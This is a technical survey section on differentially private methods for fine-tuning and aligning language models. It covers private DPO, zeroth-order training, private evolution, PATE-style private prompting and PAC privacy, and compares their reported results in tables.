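### Private preference tuning

Developers often finish training a chat model on records that each contain a prompt, two answers and the answer a person preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

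Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the choice, on the assumption that the prompt and the answers are not secret. Let v be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer. The record's DPO gradient is

−βψv,

where β is a fixed setting and ψ, between 0 and 1, is larger when the model favors the rejected answer. Reversing the choice changes the gradient to β(1 − ψ)v. Both gradients lie on the same line, so their method, PrivDPO, has to randomize only one number. It replaces ψ with

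- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the result is 1.08 with a probability of 73% and −1.08 with a probability of 27%. The average is still 0.5, so the gradient is unbiased. If the person had chosen the other answer, the same two gradients would be possible with their probabilities swapped, and neither probability would change by more than a factor of e.

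The method makes training differentially private by multiplying each record's loss by a random number. It doesn't clip gradients or add Gaussian noise, so it doesn't need per-example gradients, and the researchers could train models with up to 32 billion weights. The guarantee of ε covers one pass through the data, and each further pass adds another ε.

If the prompts are also sensitive, the whole record needs protection. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) does this by generating new preference data. The method turns each private record into a short list of numbers that describes how its two answers differ, and privately groups similar records. DP-SGD then trains a scoring model for each group. These models have few weights, so the noise vectors are short. A language model writes several answers to each public prompt,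 and a scoring model picks the best and worst as a new pair.

With ε = 2, Pythia-2.8B trained on the new pairs had a win rate of 56.5%, judged by GPT-4o on a set of conversations collected by Anthropic. Training on the real pairs gave 37.0%. The new pairs also contained answers from another language model, so better answers may explain part of the difference.

### Which gains exceed the noise between runs

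The table gives each method's main comparison. Lower is better for loss, and higher is better for accuracy.

| Method | Model and test | ε | New method | Baseline | Larger than the noise between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SelFT, Dong | OPT-350M, average accuracy on language tasks | 5 | 67.3% | 65.0% | Not established |
| DP-Muon, Kim and Fan | GPT-2, restaurant descriptions, loss | 8 | 0.513 | 0.519 (DP-Adam) | Probably, but one run each |
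| DP-Muon, Gaponov and colleagues | GPT with 30 million weights, web text, loss | 8 | 6.51 | 6.33 (DP-Adam) | No gain, one run each |
| DP-MicroAdam, Hudişteanu and colleagues | Image classifier, CIFAR-10, accuracy | 8 | 71.4% | 71.0% (DP-SGD) | Not established |
| PrivDPO, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Anthropic conversations, accuracy on preferences | 1 | 63.6% | 55% (DP-SGD, ε = 16) | Yes, but with weaker protection |

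Both averages for DP-SelFT are low compared with the 2021 scores of RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, trained with DP-Adam on similar tasks, though at a larger ε. Choosing a more suitable base model could therefore raise scores by much more than 2.35 points.

DP-MicroAdam's lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.4 points, and switching software can change such results by one or two points. At ε = 2, it scored 1.9 points below DP-SGD. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it reached 38.1%, compared with 32.4% for a DP-SGD run, but the two runs used different networks. The best DP-SGD result the paper cites is 39.2%, from a larger network with extensive tuning. The main experiments cover only images, so they provide little evidence about language models.

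PrivDPO's large lead over DP-SGD is also hard to interpret, because its ε covers only a person's choice, while DP-SGD's ε covers the whole record. The researchers also took their training settings from non-private DPO, including batches of 64 and a very small learning rate, and such settings work poorly for DP-SGD. Randomly reversing some of the choices is a better comparison because it gives the same protection as PrivDPO. At ε = 1, that method scored 60.3%, 3.3 points below PrivDPO. The researchers ran most tests once, but extra runs varied by only about one point.

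#### Why the Muon results differ

Kim and Fan's DP-Muon had a lower loss than DP-Adam at all four values of ε, by 0.003 to 0.007. DP-Muon's loss had a standard deviation of about 0.002 across runs, so the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.003. The gains at ε = 2, 4 and 8 are more than twice that, and roughly a third to a half as large as the improvement DP-Adam gets from doubling ε. The gain at ε = 1 could be due to chance.

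In this test, DP-SGD without Adam had a BLEU score of 41 at ε = 8, compared with 63 for DP-Adam, though a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap, since DP-SGD did best at the highest rate tested. A new optimizer for language models should therefore have to beat DP-Adam.

Gaponov and colleagues trained their language model from scratch at many batch sizes. DP-Muon performed best with batches of up to 256, DP-Adam with 512 to 2,048, and Scion, a relative of Muon, with 4,096 or more. Testing only one batch size could have made any of the three look best. Without privacy, Muon performed best at every batch size. On CIFAR-10, where they ran each private method three times, DP-Muon's lead was within one standard deviation at most batch sizes.

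The best private language model in this study had a loss of 6.33, while the non-private model trained with Muon reached 4.10 at the same batch size. The private models had learned little, so the ranking might change with more data and computing power. Kim and Fan started from a pretrained model, which may also explain why DP-Muon did better in their test.

Kim and Fan's bias correction lowered the loss by about 0.0005, far less than the variation between runs. But when they trained with and without it, using the same three random seeds at each of three values of ε, the corrected version had the lower validation loss in all nine pairs. The gain is probably real, but it is only about 0.1% of the loss and has little practical value.

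## Can private methods that avoid noisy gradients replace DP-SGD?

Private methods that avoid noisy gradients can be better than DP-SGD when memory is limited, the private dataset is small, or the developer has no access to the model's weights. DP-SGD is still the better choice when a large private dataset contains information that public models lack.

### Zeroth-order methods

Zeroth-order methods train a model without computing gradients. They shift all the weights a little in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two losses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DPZero*, and the team behind *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*, which calls its method DP-ZO, developed nearly the same private version. A step of DP-ZO works as follows:

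1. Draw a batch by Poisson subsampling, with expected size B. Also draw a random direction z, which has one normally distributed number per weight.
2. For each record xᵢ, compute the loss at θ + φz and at θ − φz, where φ is a small constant, and subtract the second loss from the first to get dᵢ.
3. Clip each dᵢ to the range from −C to C.
4. Add up the clipped differences, add one random number and rescale: s = (Σ clip(dᵢ) + N(0, σ²C²)) / (2φB).
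5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − ηsz.

For example, let φ = 0.001, C = 0.002 and B = 3, and suppose the three differences are 0.004, −0.001 and 0.0012. Clipping reduces the first to 0.002, so the sum is 0.0022. If the noise is −0.0007, the noisy sum is 0.0015 and s is 0.25.

Without clipping and noise, s estimates how steeply the loss rises in direction z. DP-ZO draws z without using the data, so the private records affect the update only through s, and adding noise to that one number is enough to protect them. Like DP-SGD, DP-ZO protects each record and releases the trained weights. The privacy accounting is also the same, because the worst case for DP-SGD reduces to a one-dimensional problem and s is already one-dimensional. The same σ, sampling rate and number of steps therefore give the same ε.

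Treating sz as an ordinary gradient and passing it to DP-SGD works much worse than clipping only the number s. Zhang and colleagues show that the length of sz can reach Ld, where L is the limit on gradient length and d is the number of weights, although it is usually far shorter. Clipping at Ld and adding noise in every direction gives an error bound proportional to d^(3/2). Their method clips s near its typical size, and its error bound grows with √r, where r measures how many directions the loss curves in, and only logarithmically with d.

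#### Accuracy and memory

The DP-ZO team fine-tuned OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on 1,000 records from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. The table gives the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, at ε = 1:

| Model | Weights trained | DP-ZO | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | All | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | All | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | LoRA | 75.3 | 75.4 |
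| OPT-6.7B | LoRA | 81.3 | 79.5 |
| OPT-13B | LoRA | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| OPT-66B | LoRA | 84.1 | Not run |

OPT-13B scored 46.2 without training and 86.9 after zeroth-order training without privacy. The two private methods perform about equally well when using LoRA, but DP-SGD is better when all the weights are trained.

DP-SGD's lead over DP-ZO widens as the dataset grows. On QNLI at ε = 3, with RoBERTa-base, DP-ZO reached 79.3% accuracy with 10,000 records and 79.9% with all 104,743, while DP-SGD rose from 80.5% to 87.4%. Each zeroth-order step measures the slope in only one random direction, so the method makes poor use of additional data. Testing several directions per step can help. *PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later method DP-AggZO, testing 16 directions per step, scored 82.9 on SQuAD with OPT-6.7B at ε = 2, compared with 78.5 for DPZero.

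DP-ZO saves a lot of memory because it doesn't store the data needed for a backward pass. On OPT-2.7B with sequences of 512 tokens, DP-SGD took 39.6 GB with ghost clipping and 18.1 GB with LoRA; DP-ZO trained all the weights in 11.7 GB. At 2,048 tokens, none of the DP-SGD versions fit on an 80 GB GPU, while DP-ZO needed 15.6 GB.

Zeroth-order training still needs added noise. Without it, a membership inference attack using canaries had an AUC of 0.71, about the same as against DP-SGD at ε = 10. Against DP-ZO at ε = 4, the AUC was 0.56.

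*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) proves that the privacy loss of zeroth-order training can level off if the intermediate models stay secret. The proof requires smooth losses, and the result is not yet ready for fine-tuning language models.

#### Why one noisy number allows δ = 0

With Gaussian noise, very unlikely draws can reveal almost anything about a record, and δ accounts for them. Laplace noise has no such draws because its density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). If one record shifts the sum by at most C, the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most e^(C/b). The guarantee holds with δ = 0, which researchers call pure DP.

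Laplace noise added to a whole gradient has to be scaled to the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in all the entries. For a model with d weights, that sum can be √d times the gradient's length, or 1,000 times for a million weights. For a single number, the sum and the length are equal.

Under pure DP (δ = 0) with ε = 4, DP-ZO scored 73.5 on SQuAD with OPT-13B. DP-SGD with Laplace noise scored about 47, barely better than no training. Pure DP still lowers DP-ZO's score, because the ε values of all the steps must be added in full. At δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-ZO scored 82.9 with Laplace noise and 83.9 with Gaussian noise, so the drop came mostly from the stricter accounting rather than the shape of the noise.

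### Private evolution

Private evolution produces DP synthetic text without training a model on the private data. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it from images to text:

1. Prompt a public language model to write a pool of candidate texts, such as restaurant reviews.
2. Use an embedding model to convert every candidate and every private record into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists.
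3. Give each private record one vote, which goes to the nearest candidate.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every candidate's vote count and keep the candidates with the highest noisy counts.
5. Ask the language model to rephrase the winners or fill in blanks in them, add these variations to the pool and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the developer releases the winning texts. The privacy guarantee covers each private record. The language model never receives the private records, so it can be a commercial model available only through an online service.

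One record adds one vote per round, so the sensitivity is 1. For ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise has a standard deviation of about 12 votes. A candidate can therefore stand out only if it gets votes from dozens of private records.

#### How much the votes contribute

Xie and colleagues trained small models on the synthetic texts and tested them on real ones. The table gives the small models' accuracy in percent. The last column is for models trained on texts that GPT-2-Large generated after fine-tuning with DP-SGD.

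| Test | GPT-3.5, no private data | Private evolution, GPT-3.5, ε = 1 | Private evolution, GPT-2-Large, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, GPT-2-Large, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, rating | 62.3 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| Yelp, type of business | 73.7 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| OpenReview, research area | 34.4 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 38.6 |
| OpenReview, rating | 42.0 | 43.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| PubMed abstracts, next word | 31.9 | 32.4 | 27.2 | 31.1 |

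With GPT-3.5, private evolution beat DP-SGD on four of the five tests. On two of those four, GPT-3.5 beat DP-SGD before any private voting. Voting clearly helped with Yelp ratings and research areas but added about a point or less elsewhere. When both methods used GPT-2-Large, DP-SGD was about four points better on medical abstracts, and the other results were closer. The main advantage of private evolution in this comparison is access to a stronger public model.

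Private evolution also uses much less compute than DP-SGD. Fine-tuning GPT-2-Large on Yelp with DP-SGD and generating 100,000 reviews took 1,771 GPU-hours, compared with 27 to 139 for private evolution, depending on the number of variations.

The results are similar for text with a fixed format. *Struct-Bench* (Wang, Reis and colleagues, 2025) generated conversations between people and a chatbot at a stated ε of 4. With GPT-2, 57% of the conversations from private evolution had a valid format, compared with 55% for DP-SGD when the fine-tuned model received similar instructions. Without instructions, DP-SGD produced no valid conversations. With GPT-4o, the share for private evolution rose to 86%, but its texts covered only 15% of the variety in the real data, down from 33% with GPT-2. The paper gives δ = 0 for these runs, but Gaussian noise cannot provide that, so their exact guarantee is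 unclear.

#### Why private evolution cannot supply missing facts

ContinuousBench tests facts that the public model cannot already know. Liu and colleagues ran private evolution on it for ten rounds at ε = 10, with Gemma 3 1B writing the candidates, and trained a second copy of that model on the resulting 20,000 texts:

| Corpus | No training | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Geminon (invented creatures) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
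| News | 9.6% | 9.2% |

The private records are used only to vote on the candidates, so they cannot add words to them. The creature Boreling is new to the model, so the model is very unlikely to write that Boreling is a "Frost Geminon", and votes can't select a sentence that no candidate contains. A larger ε would make the vote counts more accurate without solving this problem. DP-SGD can in principle teach the model such facts because its gradients are computed from the private text, although it also fell far short of non-private training on this benchmark.

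The small number of synthetic texts is probably not the main cause. The model's loss on the real corpus rose as it trained on the Geminon texts, so more of them would have been unlikely to help. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma did no better.

The starting prompts are another difficulty because, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out, good prompts require knowledge of what the private data looks like. Xie and colleagues could ask for reviews of steakhouses because Yelp's categories are public. But a developer who reads confidential records to write better prompts leaks information that ε does not measure.

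### Private prediction and prompting

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) is the best-known method for private prediction, which protects a model's answers rather than its weights. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on each question, and the program adds noise to the vote counts, then releases the answer with the highest noisy count. Each record is in only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote.

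The teachers label only a fixed set of public examples, which limits how much of the privacy budget their answers use. A new model, the student, trains on those labels. The developer can then publish the student and use it to answer any number of questions.

PromptPATE replaces the teachers with prompts. Each prompt gives the same public language model different private examples, so the developer doesn't have to train any teachers. The student is also a prompt, made of public examples with the noisy labels.

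Differentially private in-context learning applies the same idea to writing text:

1. Divide private records among many prompts that each ask for a similar text.
2. Have the language model predict the next token for every prompt.
3. Combine the votes or probabilities with noise and choose one token.
4. Add that token to every prompt and repeat.

The developer releases only the generated text. The prompts contain raw private records, so the organization has to keep them secret, and whoever runs the language model can read them.

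#### How the budget runs out

Suppose 100 prompts vote on each token. Changing one record can move one vote from one token to another, which changes two counts by one each, so the sensitivity is √2. Without random sampling, generating T tokens gives μ = √(2T)/σ. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a 200-token text needs noise with a standard deviation of about 12 votes, which still lets a clear majority win. For 20,000 tokens, the standard deviation would be about 120, more than the total number of votes.

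Developers can produce more text by using new records for each batch of prompts, because each record's privacy loss then comes only from the texts generated from its own batch. *How to DP-fy Your Data* estimates that 1,000 private records yield about 25 texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10. By that estimate, a corpus of 200,000 records would yield about 5,000 texts.

Some methods save privacy budget by using a public model for predictable tokens. They privately check whether the public prediction agrees with the private ones, and use budget on a private token only if it does not. PMixED instead pulls each private model's prediction towards the public one. A smaller budget per token requires a stronger pull, so PMixED's advantage over the public model almost disappears when the budget must cover a million tokens.

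Some reported values of ε are not comparable with DP-SGD's. PromptPATE's reported ε of 0.147 depends on how often its prompts agreed with one another for the particular private dataset used. The same procedure could have a much larger ε on another dataset. DP-SGD's ε is fixed before training and holds for every dataset.

Private prompts could supply new facts, since the model reads the private text directly. But a Geminon fact appears in about one record in a thousand, so a random batch of 1,000 records would contain it about once, and it would lose the vote. Grouping similar records into the same batch could help.

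### PAC privacy

PAC privacy defines privacy differently from DP, so its bounds are not values of ε. It assumes that the secret was drawn at random from a known set of possibilities and limits how much the output reveals about which one it was, measured as mutual information in nats. If the output is a single number whose variance across the possible secrets is λ, adding Gaussian noise with variance λ/(2B) keeps the mutual information to at most B nats. An output that hardly depends on the secret therefore needs little noise, while DP-SGD's noise depends on the clipping norm even if the records rarely affect the output.

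Ertan and colleagues combine this definition with zeroth-order training. They form 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of 1,000 records, with each record in exactly half of the subsets. One subset, chosen at random, is the secret. At each step, the program calculates the average loss difference for every subset and keeps only its sign. If all the possible subsets give the same sign, releasing it reveals nothing about which one is the secret. Otherwise, the program releases a randomized sign.

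An attacker who guesses whether a record is in the secret subset starts with a 50% chance of being right. With a total budget of B nats, their success rate p has to satisfy

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ B.

This allows a limited comparison with DP, by finding the ε that gives the same maximum success rate:

| Budget B, in nats | Highest success rate | ε with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 99.8% | 6 |
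| 0.33 | 88% | 2 |
| 0.11 | 73% | 1 |
| 0.008 | 56% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |

Even after this conversion, the guarantees protect different things. The more accurate of PACZero's two zero-budget versions always releases the sign that most of the subsets share, whichever subset is the secret. The model therefore reveals nothing about which subset was chosen, but it still depends on all 1,000 records. If the pool is a hospital's patient list, a patient has no guarantee that their diagnosis, or even their presence on the list, will stay private. Removing one record can flip a released sign, and no noise hides the change, so this version has no useful ε for the pool. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover what the model reveals about the pool.

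On SST-2 with OPT-1.3B, PACZero's zero-budget version scored 90.1%, while the best DP zeroth-order run at ε = 1 or below reached 86.9%, but this does not show that PACZero produces a better model for the same protection. Nine membership inference attacks did no better than chance, but they only tested whether an attacker could tell the secret subset from the rest of the pool, which had also influenced training.

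Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani applied PAC privacy to text generation, training one LoRA adapter on each of 128 subsets of the data. Their method kept at least 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning, with a per-token privacy budget small enough to limit membership inference to a success rate of about 51% after a million tokens. In one setting, an attacker could not tell whether the secret subset's adapter had memorized a planted canary, because other adapters had memorized it and the system produced it at about the same rate either way.

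### When each method is the better choice

The best method depends on what the developer can access, how much private data there is and what has to stay secret:

- **Zeroth-order training** suits developers who have the weights but too little memory for DP-SGD, especially with long sequences and about a thousand records. It is also the most practical of these training methods if the guarantee must have δ = 0.
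- **Private evolution** suits small datasets, strict privacy targets and models available only through an online service. *How to DP-fy Your Data* prefers it for fewer than about 5,000 records or an ε below 1. The public model must already know the subject well, and the developer should check how well its texts work before any private voting.
- **Private prediction and prompting** suit a limited number of answers, short texts and quick prototypes. A student model or prompt can remove the limit on use if suitable public examples exist.
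- **PAC privacy** suits cases where the only secret is which records someone selected from a known pool. It cannot replace DP-SGD when the pool itself is confidential.
- **DP-SGD** suits larger datasets, from roughly 10,000 records, whose content differs from the public model's training data. It needs access to the weights and enough computing power for large batches.

Developers can also combine methods. *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests dividing a total privacy budget of ε = 10 into ε = 9 for fine-tuning a generator with DP-SGD and ε = 1 for a private vote on which of the generated texts to keep.
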